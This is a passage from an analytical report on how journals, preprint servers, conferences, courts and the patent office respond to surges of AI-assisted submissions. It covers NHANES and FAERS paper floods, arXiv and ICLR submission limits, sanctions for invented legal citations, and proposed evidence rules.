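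Huang's data cover 11 circuits from late 1997 to late 2005. Three years into the surge, the reversal rate in each of the two crowded courts was about 4 percentage points lower than it would otherwise have been. The rate before the surge had averaged about 10% in the Second Circuit and 13% in the Ninth, so roughly a third of the appeals that would have succeeded no longer did. Reversal rates in the other circuits stayed about level. The drop also appeared when he left out self-represented litigants, and when he left out cases involving the federal government, whose lawyers were busy with the immigration appeals.

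An earlier episode in the Second Circuit provides a check. Between 1996 and 1998, judges left the court and the Senate did not confirm replacements, leaving five of its 13 seats empty. Reversals fell, then rebounded after the Senate filled four of the seats. A change in legal doctrine could explain this pattern only if it was undone within two years. The judges' politics do not explain it either, because the share of judges appointed by Democrats rose both when judges left and when new ones joined.

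Huang's records contain little information about individual cases, and only two circuits experienced the surge, so some other change in those two courts could have contributed. The larger uncertainty is whether the drop in reversals left mistakes uncorrected. Frakes and Wasserman could compare US patents with decisions abroad, but Huang had no second decision to compare with each civil ruling, and some of the rulings that survived may have been correct. He suggests that an appeals court with too little time to study a case properly could sensibly defer to the trial judge, who has heard the evidence. Ordering such a court to review rulings more closely without giving it more time could introduce errors.

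Nobody seems to have noticed the change at the time. The courts kept citing the same formal standards of review, and the number of civil appeals hardly moved, so litigants apparently did not react to their worse chances. Judge Richard Posner had suspected in 1996 that heavy caseloads were making appeals courts more deferential. Ten years later, just after the period Huang studied, he wrote that the courts had absorbed their growing caseloads "relatively painlessly" and that he had no impression that quality had fallen. The Bar Standards Board's assurance that its decisions remain as good as ever deserves some skepticism, because experienced insiders can miss a substantial change in outcomes.

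### Which way overloaded reviewers err

Overloaded patent examiners approve more applications, and overloaded appeals judges uphold more rulings. Both make more of the decisions that take the least work to justify. An examiner needs an argument to refuse a patent but little justification to grant one. Judge Ruggero Aldisert similarly warned that appeals judges may affirm some cases because a reversal requires a time-consuming, researched opinion.

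Drug approvals fit this explanation less well, because a company has to show that its drug is safe and effective before the FDA approves it. If the deadline studies are right, the pressure to decide on time weakened that requirement in practice. But those studies track safety problems only in approved drugs. They would miss any good drugs that hurried reviewers refused, so they cannot show which kind of error increased more.

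Patent data also provide evidence about wrongful refusals, because rejected applicants can appeal. According to Jotwell, applicants refused by hurried examiners were no more likely to appeal than other refused applicants. This suggests that the errors added by overload at the patent office were mostly false approvals.

The direction of error should therefore depend on the institution's rules. A caseworker at a professional regulator can usually close a complaint with less work than opening an investigation would take, so overload there should produce more wrongful refusals. This is consistent with the solicitors' regulator passing on fewer reports for investigation even as more came in, although weaker complaints could also explain this. The models of overloaded journals discussed earlier assume that hurried reviewers accept more flawed work, which is reasonable for the patent office but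 could be wrong for institutions where refusing is easier.

Reviewers can also postpone a decision without having to justify the delay. Production quotas limit this for patent examiners, and appeals judges face pressure from colleagues who track late opinions. Where nothing discourages delay, a heavier workload may lengthen the backlog before it makes decisions worse.

### What applies to floods caused by AI

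These studies apply to evidence demands because reading additional material takes reviewers' time, just as additional cases do. A US patent examiner spent about 19 hours on an average application. If the office required a new document that took two hours to read and allowed no extra time, the examiner would have about 10% less time for everything else. That loss is at the lower end of the cuts in time that come with a promotion, and each promotion was associated with roughly two or three more grants per 100 applications. Like the journal's compulsory appendix, the document would have to prevent at least as many false approvals as it caused. If the office allowed the two extra hours instead, the same examiners would decide nearly 10% fewer applications a year.

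Huang's results also suggest that a surge in cases can affect unrelated litigants. Civil litigants in the Second and Ninth Circuits became less likely to win when immigration appeals surged. If the increase in self-represented lawsuits is taking up trial judges' time in the same way, it could be changing outcomes in disputes between companies with expensive lawyers. Studies of self-represented cases alone would miss this effect.

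The sizes of these effects are less likely to carry over. Frakes and Wasserman could isolate the effect of time because the quality of applications stayed about the same, and Huang chose cases unrelated to the surge so that changes in the cases themselves would not affect the results. In a surge caused by AI, the submissions change as well. If more of them are flawed, reviewers will approve more flawed ones even if they miss the same share as before. Having less time for each submission would increase that number further.

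Huang warns against applying his estimates to other surges, partly because courts may reach tipping points. Patent examiners lost about half their review time over several promotions, and their grant rates gradually fell back as they adjusted to each cut. Reviewers may not have time to adjust if submissions to their institution keep growing.

Immigration appeals were also easy to recognize. In October 2005, the Second Circuit began moving them onto a separate track without routine oral argument, which protected time for other cases. Submissions written with AI appear in every type of case, mixed in with other submissions, so a court would have to identify them before it could put them on a separate track.

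## Before and after: journals and preprint servers that raised their demands

Since 2024, scientific publishers have tightened their rules several times in response to papers that AI makes easy to write. The best-documented case involves papers that search public health data for a link between one factor and one disease. Four publishers faced the same surge of these papers and responded differently, so we can roughly compare what different demands achieve.

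### Papers from public health data

Every two years, staff of the US National Health and Nutrition Examination Survey (NHANES) interview, examine and test around 10,000 people, and anyone can download the results. *Explosion of formulaic research articles, including inappropriate study designs and false discoveries* (Suchak, Aliu and colleagues, 2025) identified 341 papers from the past decade that each linked a single factor in these data, such as vitamin D, to a single health condition. Researchers published about four such papers a year from 2014 to 2021, then 33 in 2022, 82 in 2023 and 190 in 2024 up to early October.

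The rise began before ChatGPT's release in late 2022, so chatbots cannot explain all of it. Free software that downloads and analyzes NHANES data had already made these papers quick to produce. Suchak and colleagues suspect that paper mills, which secretly sell low-quality or fabricated manuscripts to researchers who need publications, have added AI to this process, but they could not show which papers came from mills.

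The number of possible analyses is very large. The latest survey has over 700 variables, which form about 245,000 pairs. If no variables were related, a program that tested every pair at the usual 0.05 threshold would still find about 12,000 "significant" links. It could then repeat the tests on men only, people over 60, or different years. The ten surveys from 1999 to 2018 alone can be divided into 55 unbroken date ranges.

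Of 14 papers on one measure of inflammation, ten used only some of the available years of NHANES data. Two of those ten linked the measure to diabetes, one with data from 2003–2018 and the other with data from 2017–2020, although NHANES had diabetes data for 1999–2020. A search for a significant result would produce this pattern, but the pattern does not prove that the authors searched for one.

Another 28 papers each linked depression to a single factor. The factors were all different, though a few were closely related, and none of the papers corrected for the others' tests. When Suchak and colleagues applied a correction for 28 tests, only 13 of the links remained significant. Even this correction is lenient, because it counts only published links and not those that researchers tested and dropped.

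A second flood of papers drew on the FDA's Adverse Event Reporting System (FAERS), which holds 31.8 million voluntary reports of side effects and medication errors. Researchers look for side effects that people report unusually often for one drug. If 4% of the reports about a drug mention a rash, but only 1% of the reports about all other drugs do, the drug may be causing rashes, or news coverage of the rashes may have led people to report more of them. Retraction Watch's *Journal bans drug safety database papers as they flood the literature* puts the number of these studies at around 100 in 2021 and 600 in 2024. One study listed pulmonary hypertension as a side effect of sildenafil, which doctors prescribe to treat that condition.

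The method itself is useful. Charles Khouri, a pharmacologist who has studied the surge in these papers, told Retraction Watch that perhaps 60% to 70% of the changes to drug labels after approval come from databases like FAERS. One such analysis gave early warning that the diabetes drug pioglitazone might cause bladder cancer. But false warnings can lead patients to stop taking drugs they need, and journals find bad papers hard to retract because usually nobody has faked anything. At the time of the article, journals had retracted only two FAERS papers.

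*Quantifying new threats to health and biomedical literature integrity* (Spick, Onoja and colleagues, 2026) compared publication counts for 36 health datasets with forecasts based on earlier trends, and flagged nine that showed signs of exploitation by paper mills. Researchers published 23,005 papers using those nine in 2025, about twice the forecast. Some of the excess is probably legitimate, since AI also helps careful researchers work faster.

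### Four responses

In July 2024, Frontiers, whose journals had published 22% of the 341 NHANES papers, began requiring authors who used Mendelian randomization to confirm their findings in independent data. This method uses genetic differences between people to study the effects of factors such as body weight. In May 2025, Frontiers extended the requirement to all studies of health datasets.

PLOS, a nonprofit publisher, adopted a similar rule later that year. Cunha, de Bruijn and colleagues (2025) write in *Setting the standard for high-quality studies using open health datasets* that PLOS journals automatically reject these studies unless the authors add work, such as experiments, that validates the results and shows their contribution. PLOS's own announcement was milder, describing common standards for the research question and the age of the data, and a reporting checklist.

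The Journal of Global Health asks authors for five declarations instead of new data, set out in *Journal of Global Health's Guidelines for Reporting Analyses of Big Data Repositories* (Rudan, Song and colleagues, 2025). Authors must list every paper based on big data repositories that each co-author has published in the past three years, explain what makes the study original, list earlier papers on similar questions in the same dataset, explain how they corrected for multiple tests, and say how they used AI chatbots. The submission then goes to peer review as usual. Rudan and colleagues acknowledge that the scheme relies on honest answers.

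*Expert Opinion on Drug Safety*, a Taylor & Francis journal, went furthest when it stopped considering FAERS studies that its editors had not invited, in late July 2025. It had published 174 FAERS studies in 2024, nearly 60% of its output. Its publisher says methodological problems in such papers led to a rejection rate above 80%. Even with extra resources, the journal struggled to assess them all before review.

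External validation is the best of these demands at removing chance findings. A false link that passes in one dataset has about a one-in-40 chance of being significant in the same direction in a second. But a program that started with 12,000 false links would still end up with about 300 if the second dataset measured the same things and was also free to download. A demand for experiments or new patients is much harder for AI to satisfy.

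Validation also does little to expose links that are real but misleading. Suppose richer people eat more fish and have less depression. Fish will then seem to prevent depression in every country where that is true, and adding more datasets from those countries won't reveal the error. Cunha and colleagues' advice to authors includes using populations in which such background factors differ, for example a country where poorer people eat the most fish.

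Validation also doesn't make a finding worth publishing. Elena Vicario, Frontiers' head of research integrity, told Retraction Watch that the publisher was concerned about redundant analyses that add little. A finding can be redundant even if it holds up in two datasets. The Journal of Global Health's questions about originality and earlier work address redundancy more directly, although a chatbot can draft the answers.

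### Results at Frontiers

Vicario said that *Frontiers in Pharmacology* had rejected 739 FAERS submissions since July 2024 and published nine since updating its author guidelines in 2025. These figures can't be combined into an acceptance rate because they cover different periods. The rejection count starts about ten months before the validation rule applied to FAERS studies, and the journal published many such papers in those months. Some of the 739 would have been rejected under the old standards too.

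The number of published papers is easier to compare. The journal published more than 120 FAERS studies in 2024, or about ten a month. After the guidelines changed, it published nine by mid-September, or about two a month if the change came in May. It may have accepted some of those nine before the change.

The rule worked in the narrow sense that it was almost certainly the main reason for the drop, even though this before-and-after comparison has no control group. The drop was steep, it followed a rule designed to cause it, and FAERS papers kept appearing elsewhere. The comparison cannot show whether the nine papers were better than the earlier ones, or how many of the rejected papers were sound. To find out, someone would have to assess a sample of accepted and rejected papers without knowing which were which.

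It also can't show how many authors the rule deterred from submitting. Suchak and colleagues' study appeared in the same month as the rule, and the bad publicity alone could have discouraged some authors. Because publishers changed their rules at different times in 2025, a researcher could compare journals that had already acted with similar ones that had not. But if authors took their rejected papers to journals without a rule, those journals would publish more, and the comparison would overstate how many papers the rule prevented.

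### Where rejected papers go

Some evidence suggests that papers moved to other journals, but it is not conclusive. *Expert Opinion on Drug Safety* and *Frontiers in Pharmacology* together published about half of the FAERS studies that appeared in 2024. Both had restricted such studies by the end of July 2025, yet by September more had appeared that year than in all of 2024. Many of those papers were probably in progress before the rules changed. Authors also have many other outlets, since the 341 NHANES papers appeared in 147 journals.

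Authors can change datasets as well as journals. By July 2025, Spick and colleagues had flagged five datasets, and by 2026 the list had grown to nine. The additions included MIMIC, a hospital database, and CHARLS, a Chinese survey of older people. This change is consistent with authors leaving the datasets that editors had learned to distrust. But the newer study also covered another year of growth, so the four additions might have reached the list anyway.

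Researchers may also have switched from one type of study to another. Frontiers restricted Mendelian randomization studies in July 2024, and the number of FAERS studies in its pharmacology journal quadrupled that year. The restriction cannot be the only cause, however, because FAERS studies had started to increase in 2023.

### arXiv's rules

arXiv's volunteer moderators do not review papers in depth. They check that a submission is relevant and meets basic scholarly standards, so they are poorly equipped to deal with thousands of plausible papers that say little.

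In fall 2025, arXiv began requiring proof of successful peer review for computer science surveys, which summarize existing research, and position papers, which argue for an opinion. arXiv had been receiving hundreds of surveys a month, many of them little more than annotated lists of references, according to 404 Media. A moderator can confirm in a few minutes that a journal has accepted a paper, but the rule passes the work of reading it to journals and conferences that are also short of reviewers.

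First-time submitters may also need an endorsement from an established arXiv author in their field. Someone who knows an endorser can get this quickly, but a newcomer without contacts may struggle to find anyone willing.

In May 2026, arXiv announced a one-year ban for authors who submit AI output that they clearly have not checked. Signs of this include references to papers that don't exist and leftover chatbot instructions to fill in the real experimental numbers. According to CERN Courier (2026), banned authors can ask for reinstatement after a year, but some must first get papers, typically three, through peer review elsewhere.

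The main objection is that arXiv can't enforce the ban at this scale. In Times Higher Education's *Ban for authors submitting AI content ‘welcome but unenforceable’* (2026), Reese Richardson, who studies research integrity, cites an estimate that thousands of arXiv papers a year will contain invented references. Staff would have to judge each case and answer appeals. If they pursued only a few, he argues, authors would have little reason to change. At an hour each, 5,000 cases a year would occupy about three full-time employees.

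arXiv's scientific director, Steinn Sigurðsson, gave CERN Courier an account that answers part of this. A detection program picks out suspect papers, readers report others, and arXiv acts only on "incontrovertible evidence," which should keep most cases short. But he also said that the growing number of papers held back for checking puts a major strain on staff and moderators, and that detection tools soon go out of date as authors adapt.

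A severe penalty can deter people even when few are caught. If an author would lose the value of ten papers from a year's ban, the fabrication formula given earlier implies that catching about one offender in eleven is enough. This threat works on a researcher who depends on arXiv. Another research integrity specialist, Anna Abalkina, told Times Higher Education that she welcomed the ban because it is aimed mainly at paper mills. But a mill sells authorship to many people, so a ban would often fall on a client who has already paid.

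Authors can also have an AI program check their references before they submit. This will keep invented sources from reaching readers, but a worthless paper with real references will still pass.

On October 1, 2026, arXiv limited everyone to two submissions a month. Boboris (2026), in *Fair Moderation, Equitable Access, and AI*, explains that practical limits on how fast people could write papers once meant that moderators had to restrain only a few unusually prolific submitters. She calls the new rule a stopgap while arXiv improves its tools. Submissions had nearly doubled in two years, and those from September 2026 alone led to almost 9,000 support tickets. The technology journalist 闻乐 (2026) reports that arXiv complained particularly about thin papers and "salami papers," which split one study into several.

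Rejected papers count toward the limit because moderators have spent time on them too, which gives authors a reason to hold back doubtful papers. But the blogger telescoper (2026) points out that the limit applies only to the person who submits, so co-authors can take turns. Three people who always publish together can still post six papers a month.

Avasthi (2026) objects that the amount of science entering the record now depends on how much time volunteers have, even though researchers with AI and automated laboratories can get from a question to a result in days. That is a fair description of the rule, but someone who reaches the limit can wait a month or post the paper on another site, a much smaller loss than rejection by a journal.

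### Conference rules

Machine learning researchers publish mainly at annual conferences, which review thousands of papers in a few months. One of the largest, the International Conference on Learning Representations (ICLR), told authors that for its 2026 meeting it would reject papers without review if they contained invented references or failed to disclose extensive use of AI. Some authors had also submitted several slightly reworded versions of the same paper, and the organizers promised severe consequences for anyone who did this.

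Enforcing the rule on references took a lot of work. According to a retrospective by ICLR (2026), a program looked up each reference in several databases and on the web, but it raised many false alarms, for example when authors had translated a foreign title into English, so at least three people checked every paper with flagged references. The organizers desk-rejected 779 of 19,525 submissions (4%) for violations of all kinds. They say invented references partly explain why this rate was higher than in past years.

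It would be hard to tell from the 2026 results whether the rule improved the accepted papers. During the discussion period, someone published the identities of many authors and reviewers, so the organizers reset scores and assigned new people to oversee the papers. Any difference from earlier years could be due to that disruption.

ICLR also asks authors to review papers. Anyone who submitted three or more papers had to review at least six, and every submission was supposed to have an author who would review at least three. Unlike a longer form, this requirement adds reviewing labor with each submission. But it only helps if the authors are competent to review, and about 20% of the 2026 submissions had no author among the reviewers.

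For 2027, ICLR has limited each author to one paper that has no author qualified to review. It reports that about a quarter of such papers were desk-rejected in 2026, and that the rest were accepted at half the rate of papers with an author on the reviewing committee. (ICLR must have counted desk rejections differently for this figure, because a quarter of these papers would be more than 779.) About 40% of these papers came from authors who had submitted several. If each of those authors had submitted exactly two, the limit would remove about 4% of all submissions.

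The conference also capped every author at 20 papers. Fewer than 0.2% of authors exceeded that in 2026, and none had more than 20 accepted. The organizers think a much lower limit would be defensible, but they worried about junior researchers, who often can't control how many papers their supervisor joins.

### Caps and fees at journals

Several journals adopted limits of their own in 2026. The table gives the details that Lawford collected, alongside the limits at arXiv and ICLR.

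| Venue | Limit | Whose allowance a paper uses |
|---|---|---|
| arXiv | 2 submissions a month | The submitter's |
| ICLR 2027 | 20 papers, or 1 if no author qualifies as a reviewer | Every author's |
| *The Accounting Review* | 8 first-round submissions in any 24 months | Each author's |
| *Journal of Public Administration Research and Theory* (JPART), from January 2027 | 3 submissions a year, with at most 2 desk rejections | Every listed author's |

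JPART's rule on desk rejections penalizes careless submissions more than serious ones. If the journal rejects an author's first two papers of the year without review, the author loses the third submission otherwise allowed that year.

*California Management Review* already capped submissions per author, but found the caps insufficient as submissions rose sharply, and added a submission fee in September 2026. Per-author caps don't limit the number of authors, so a journal can still be overwhelmed if AI brings in enough new ones. Lawford adds that a cap at one journal may send papers to another that has none. These limits are too recent to judge by their results, and a fall in submissions would prove little, since a binding cap reduces them automatically. A better test would be whether editors desk-reject a smaller share of submissions, which would suggest that authors are holding back their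 weakest papers.

Counting a paper against every author prevents co-authors from taking turns, but it can penalize students who broke no rule. If a professor is on 21 papers at a conference with a limit of 20, the paper rejected may be a student's only submission. Cao, Li and colleagues prove in *Dissecting Submission Limit in Desk-Rejections* that a conference cannot always avoid this unfairness when there are more than three authors in total. ICLR's organizers also acknowledge that the limit of one gives qualified reviewers an incentive to offer their names for papers they did not work on, and say they are watching for such arrangements.

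### Demands that editors can check in minutes

Some of these demands speed up desk rejection because they are quick to check. Software can count an author's submissions or confirm a payment. At *Expert Opinion on Drug Safety*, an editor can tell from the abstract alone that an uninvited paper uses FAERS. At Frontiers, an editor can see within a few minutes that a paper has no second dataset. If two referees would otherwise have spent five hours each on the 739 rejected papers, the journal saved them about 7,400 hours. The true saving is smaller, because editors would have stopped many of these papers anyway. Frontiers says in *Research integrity* that its staff reject around 45% of manuscripts across all its journals before peer review.

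When a paper does have a second dataset, checking takes much longer. A referee has to judge whether the two datasets measure the same thing, whether the same bias affects both, and whether the authors tried several other datasets first. The validation rule therefore saves time only while most authors fail to comply. Once programs routinely add a second open dataset, editors will have to send more papers to referees.

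The Journal of Global Health's declarations also vary in how easily an editor can check them. An editor can search for a co-author's recent papers in minutes, and a list of 27 similar studies is informative. Finding an earlier paper that the authors left out takes perhaps an hour. Nobody can tell from the manuscript how many tests the authors ran, and nobody can reliably tell how much of it a chatbot wrote. Cunha and colleagues recommend registering the analysis plan in advance, which would give reviewers something to compare with the finished paper. Even a registered plan is weak evidence when the data are already public, because authors can run the analysis before they register the plan.

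Rules aimed at AI text do not obviously make desk rejection faster. ICLR's reference check needed several people for each flagged paper. At the journal *Organization Science*, submissions rose by 42% after ChatGPT's release, according to a study that Lawford cites. Most of the increase came from manuscripts with substantial AI-generated text, which editors were much more likely to desk-reject. Those rejections protected referees, but editors had to look at thousands of pages that they would not otherwise have received.

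### Who is shut out

A demand for new experiments or patients is hardest to meet for researchers without laboratories or money, to whom public data had been especially valuable. Rudan and colleagues write that the current generation of researchers in poorer countries is the first that can work freely with large datasets their own institutions could never have afforded to create. The Journal of Global Health chose declarations, which take time but don't require a grant, partly to avoid discouraging these researchers. Rumi Chunara, a researcher who sometimes uses public data, says in NYU's *Journals and Publishers Crack Down on Research From Open Health Data Sets* that such checklists take a lot of time but lead to good work, and that the stricter publishers' rules are reasonable too.

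Refusing uninvited papers excludes careful researchers too, and favors people the editors already know. Liu Wei of Zhengzhou University, whom Retraction Watch had named as a frequent author of FAERS studies, replied in the comments that his team had published about two a year, each the work of a different graduate student. He proposed stricter review instead, including a check on whether a study has a clear research question. Another commenter answered that there are far too few competent referees for that. If so, the journal had to either exclude some good studies by rule or review all submissions badly.

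These rules also affect countries unequally. Of the 316 NHANES papers published from 2021 to 2024, 292 had a lead author at a Chinese institution. Clinicians in some countries need publications for promotion but get little time or money for research, which gives them a reason to produce papers this way or buy them. Rudan and colleagues warn editors not to treat an author's country as evidence against a paper. A rule about the data at least applies to everyone, whereas an editor who is short of time may start to judge papers by where their authors work.

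Another possible response is to restrict access to the data, which would exclude even more people. Many journals have encouraged open data so that other scientists can check results, but *Safeguarding open science from exploitative practices* points out that open data also makes it easier to mass-produce papers. Restricting access may not stop such papers, since UK Biobank, a large British health dataset that researchers must apply to use, is one of the nine on Spick and colleagues' list.

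## Rule changes at courts and patent offices

A federal court can't stop considering a whole type of case the way a journal can stop considering a whole type of study. The US Constitution protects the right to ask the courts for a remedy, and someone a court turns away often has nowhere else to take the dispute, while an author can submit a study elsewhere. The federal rules don't even let a clerk refuse a document just because its format is wrong. Judges must also read the filings of self-represented litigants generously, looking for a valid claim behind clumsy wording.

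A judge can dismiss a weak complaint early, but someone has to read it first. At this stage, the judge usually assumes the alleged facts are true and asks whether they would entitle the plaintiff to a remedy. A complaint that lacks the necessary facts should still fail however fluently it is written, but fluent legal prose can make the omission harder to notice.

### Certificates and fines

In June 2023 a federal judge in New York fined two lawyers and their firm $5,000 in *Mata v. Avianca* because their brief cited fake cases generated by ChatGPT. Three weeks earlier, Judge Brantley Starr in Texas had begun requiring lawyers to certify either that they had not used generative AI or that a person had checked its output. Other judges issued their own versions of the requirement. According to Bloomberg Law's *Pro Se Workers’ AI Assists Lead Courts to Warnings, Sanctions* (2026), some courts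 now require filers to certify that they have verified their briefs, while others ban generative AI for both lawyers and self-represented litigants.

A judge learns very little from a statement that AI helped to write a brief, since careful and careless users would both make it. A certificate of accuracy adds little legal force, because anyone who signs a federal filing already certifies that they made a reasonable inquiry. It mainly serves to warn people who don't know that chatbots invent cases. The federal appeals court for Texas, Louisiana and Mississippi proposed a certificate in November 2023 and dropped the idea the following June. According to Mondaq's *Federal Evidence Rulemaking on AI Hits Pause*, the federal court in Alexandria, Virginia, doesn't plan any special orders on AI either, but lawyers there who cite nonexistent cases should expect sanctions.

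Disclosure is more useful when a court relies on someone's personal judgment. *UK judge instructs expert witnesses to be transparent about AI use* (So, 2026) reports a disclosure instruction that follows a recommendation by the Civil Justice Council, an advisory body for the courts of England and Wales. A judge who learns that a chatbot drafted an expert's conclusions can ask which of them the expert actually reached.

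Judges have been lenient with people who represent themselves. Bloomberg Law describes an Oklahoma wrestling coach whose motion against his former employer cited fictitious cases. The employer asked for $7,000 for the time it had spent on the motion. In March 2026 the judge fined him $500, less than a third of what he had already paid for a course on AI hallucinations and ethics. In New York's state courts, at least 13 cases in a year led to sanctions or warnings over false material, and six of them involved people who represented themselves, according to Bloomberg Law's *NY Judges Go Easy on AI Mistakes When They Come From Non-Lawyers* (2026).

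Whether small fines are enough depends on who is checking. Suppose an invented case costs nothing to produce and the opposing lawyer catches nine in ten. Under the fabrication formula given earlier, a $500 fine then deters anyone who expects to gain less than $4,500 from the invention. If neither side has a lawyer and only one in five is caught, the same fine deters only those who expect to gain less than $125. The formula also applies only to people who know they are bluffing. Many litigants seem to believe what the chatbot told them, so they see no risk of a fine and aren't deterred by it.

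Courts could instead ask for a link to each cited case in a free public database. Finding the links takes the filer a few minutes per case, and software could confirm that they work. Asking for copies is a weaker check because copies can be fabricated. When the judge in *Mata* ordered the lawyers to produce the cases they had cited, they filed text that ChatGPT had made up. A working link shows that a case exists but doesn't show that it supports the argument.

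It is not known whether certificates or fines have reduced the number of invented citations. Rules differ between judges, so a researcher could study this by comparing filings under different judges in the same courthouse.

### People who keep filing

Courts can restrict litigants who abuse the system. On November 18, 2026, a Florida appeals court told the clerk to reject any further filings from a disbarred lawyer in his case unless a lawyer in good standing had signed them. Hill (2026) reports in *Disbarred attorney 'flooded' court with AI filings, panel says* that the disbarred lawyer had filed more than 70 documents since April 2025, many of them written with AI. The judges called abusive AI filing "a serious threat to the orderly administration of justice."

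Such an order is based on a person's own conduct, so it doesn't keep people out merely because they are poor. Issuing one takes work, because federal appeals courts generally expect a judge to warn the litigant, allow a reply, explain which filings were abusive and restrict no more than necessary. It can also do little about the wider surge in filings, since complaints that looked AI-written came disproportionately from people who had not sued before.

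Licensed lawyers can cause the same problem. In *Judges Warn That AI-Generated Lawslop Is Getting So Bad*, Wilkins (2026) describes three Florida appeals judges who criticized a family lawyer for using AI to produce "frivolous, scattershot arguments." A rule requiring a lawyer's signature would not have stopped these arguments.

### Weak claims and poor claimants

One argument for welcoming AI in court is that few people can afford a lawyer. Bloomberg Law cites an index by the World Justice Project, a research organization, that ranks the United States 112th of 143 countries for accessible and affordable civil justice. Vera Scanlon, a federal magistrate judge in New York, said that some self-represented litigants now file better complaints and more informed replies. She has also read a brief that seemed to make sense but cited cases that did not exist.

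Other judges, such as Patrick Schiltz in Minnesota, see the surge in filings as a threat to the courts. Lawyers for employers told Bloomberg Law that self-represented workers use AI to file many submissions and complicated document requests, which prolongs cases and makes them more expensive to settle. Lee (2026), in *A surge of AI-generated lawsuits is causing servicers pain*, reports similar complaints from lawyers for mortgage companies, who keep seeing invented citations and arguments that courts rejected long ago. These lawyers represent the defendants, so they have an interest in describing the suits as worthless.

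If defending against a hopeless suit costs $50,000, a company may sensibly pay $10,000 to end it. Before chatbots, a plaintiff without a lawyer often couldn't keep up with the paperwork long enough to credibly threaten a company with that expense. The slight rise in settlements since ChatGPT's release could partly reflect companies paying to avoid defense costs, which makes it less reliable evidence that the new cases are at least as strong as earlier ones.

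Low success rates don't settle the argument either. A 2018 study cited in ABA Journal's *With support from AI, more pro se cases hit court dockets* found that self-represented plaintiffs lost 96% of the time between 1998 and 2017. Some had no case, and others had a good one but missed a deadline or sued the wrong party. If AI mainly helped plaintiffs with good cases, more plaintiffs should be winning, but in the cases Shah and Levy followed, clear wins stayed below 1%. AI may have improved the complaints without yet helping people through the later stages of a lawsuit.

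The demands that courts make, or could make, differ in how well they tell a weak claim from a poor claimant.

| Demand | What a claimant without money needs | What the court learns |
|---|---|---|
| Lawyer's signature | A volunteer, or several hundred dollars | A lawyer was willing to sign |
| Higher filing fee | The money, or a waiver | The claimant hopes to win more than the fee |
| Statement that AI was used | Nothing | Almost nothing |
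| Link to each cited case | An hour online | The cases exist |
| Form asking who did what and when, with documents from the time | An afternoon, and papers the claimant may already have | Whether the facts could support a claim |
| Fifteen-minute video hearing | A phone and time off work | Whether the claimant can explain the facts |

The signature and fee requirements mostly test whether a person can pay. The form and the hearing come closest to testing the claim itself, but a form is useful only if people answer it truthfully, and a hearing takes a judge's time. A 15-minute hearing in each of the 41,490 self-represented cases of fiscal 2025 would take about 10,400 hours, or about nine hours a year for each of the roughly 1,200 district and magistrate judges, not counting preparation. The hearings would probably save more time than they took if they showed even a tenth of the cases to be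 hopeless.

Courts already examine some poor plaintiffs' cases more closely. When a judge waives the filing fee, federal law requires the judge to dismiss the case at any point if it proves frivolous, and many courts check for this before the defendant has to respond. Courts don't automatically do this check for plaintiffs who pay the fee, who account for most of the recent increase. Extending the check to every self-represented complaint would treat rich and poor plaintiffs alike, but it would give courts more to read.

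### Rule 707 and evidence from machines

Courts also have to decide which evidence a jury may see. Under Federal Rule of Evidence 702, a party who calls an expert must show that the expert probably used enough data and a reliable method, and applied the method properly. But it is unclear whether the rule applies when a police technician runs a facial recognition program and prints the result without knowing anything about how the program works, because the technician isn't testifying as an expert.

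Proposed Rule 707 would apply Rule 702's tests for expert testimony to machine-generated evidence when no expert presents it. The judges and lawyers who draft the evidence rules voted 8–1 in May 2025 to publish the proposal for comment, with the Justice Department dissenting, according to Proskauer's *Machine Generated Evidence Challenges the Federal Rules*.

Furman (2026), in *Report of the Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules*, writes that most commenters on the draft rule found the term "machine-generated" too broad. A few thought there was not yet a problem to solve, while groups such as the American Civil Liberties Union replied that AI evidence was already reaching trials without experts, especially in criminal cases. The committee redrafted the rule to cover only artificial intelligence, require advance notice to the other side, and ordinarily require an expert to explain how the system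 produced its result. In exceptional circumstances, other proof, such as convincing validation tests, could suffice.

Rule 707 is not in force. On May 7, 2026, the committee decided not to publish the new draft until it had consulted technical experts. Bloomberg Law's *Proposed FRE 707 Stalls* (2026) estimated that no version could take effect for more than three years. Officials have since moved slowly toward shelving their work on AI rules, according to Law360's *Judiciary Stuck In AI Rulemaking Rut As Attys, Judges Protest*.

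The rule's effect on people without money would depend on which side offers the evidence. It would protect a poor defendant from an untested program that the prosecution relies on. But a patient who sues a hospital, can't afford a medical expert, and offers a chatbot's analysis of the records instead would have to hire an expert to get the analysis admitted. That is probably the right result when nobody has tested the chatbot on such cases. If good tests existed, the exception for other proof would matter a great deal to such patients.

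The committee is also working on a rule for deepfakes, which are fabricated recordings or images that look real. The present standard for authentication is low, and a witness who says a recording is genuine will usually satisfy it. Under draft Rule 901(c), a party who calls a recording fake would first have to present evidence of fabrication. The party offering the recording would then have to persuade the judge that it is probably authentic.

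The draft protects review capacity by requiring proof that a recording is genuine only after an opponent produces evidence that it was fabricated. If each proof took four hours, requiring one for all 1,000 recordings would take 4,000 hours, while requiring one only for the 20 that opponents had evidence against would take 80. The draft also stops people from casting doubt on genuine evidence just by calling it a deepfake.

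It is weak against fakes that leave no trace. *Proof Is Becoming a Subscription* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that Shira Anderson of OpenAI said at the committee's October 2026 meeting that she did not expect any scientific method to be able to detect AI images in the future. Challengers would then depend on other clues, such as missing original files or gaps in the record of who had held them, and a litigant who can't pay a forensic examiner may not find these.

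Brinsa reports that 15 of the 931 federal judges who answered a survey in early 2026 had seen a litigant challenge evidence as a deepfake. That count leaves out state courts and any fakes that nobody noticed. Because there have been few reported challenges so far, the committee has chosen to keep the draft ready without adopting it. Ontario is moving faster. Wilbur (2026) reports in *Ontario to formalize civil procedure rules on AI-generated evidence* that the province's rules committee expected to have text on AI evidence and deepfakes by November 2026.

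### Pricing the size of a patent application

The US patent office also has to consider every proper application whose owner pays the fees. The examiner has to search for earlier disclosures and decide whether the claims are clear, whether they cover something the law allows people to patent, and whether the description would teach a skilled person to make and use the invention. Examiners do all this from documents. Inventors don't have to build anything, and they may describe experiments nobody has run, as long as they don't claim the experiments were run. An AI system can easily write such descriptions, and examiners have no laboratory to test them in.

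The US Patent and Trademark Office has, if anything, loosened its demands on applicants. Its April 2024 guidance created no general duty to disclose the use of AI, though whoever signs an application must check its contents. Its February 2024 guidance on inventorship required that a person contribute significantly to each claim made with AI's help. In November 2025 the office withdrew that inventorship guidance and said that ordinary inventorship law applies, with AI treated as a tool.

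The office has made large applications more expensive and small ones more attractive. The table gives the terms at launch, with the standard fees for large companies.

| Measure | Terms | Start |
|---|---|---|
| Extra claims | $200 for each claim beyond 20, up from $100 | January 2025 |
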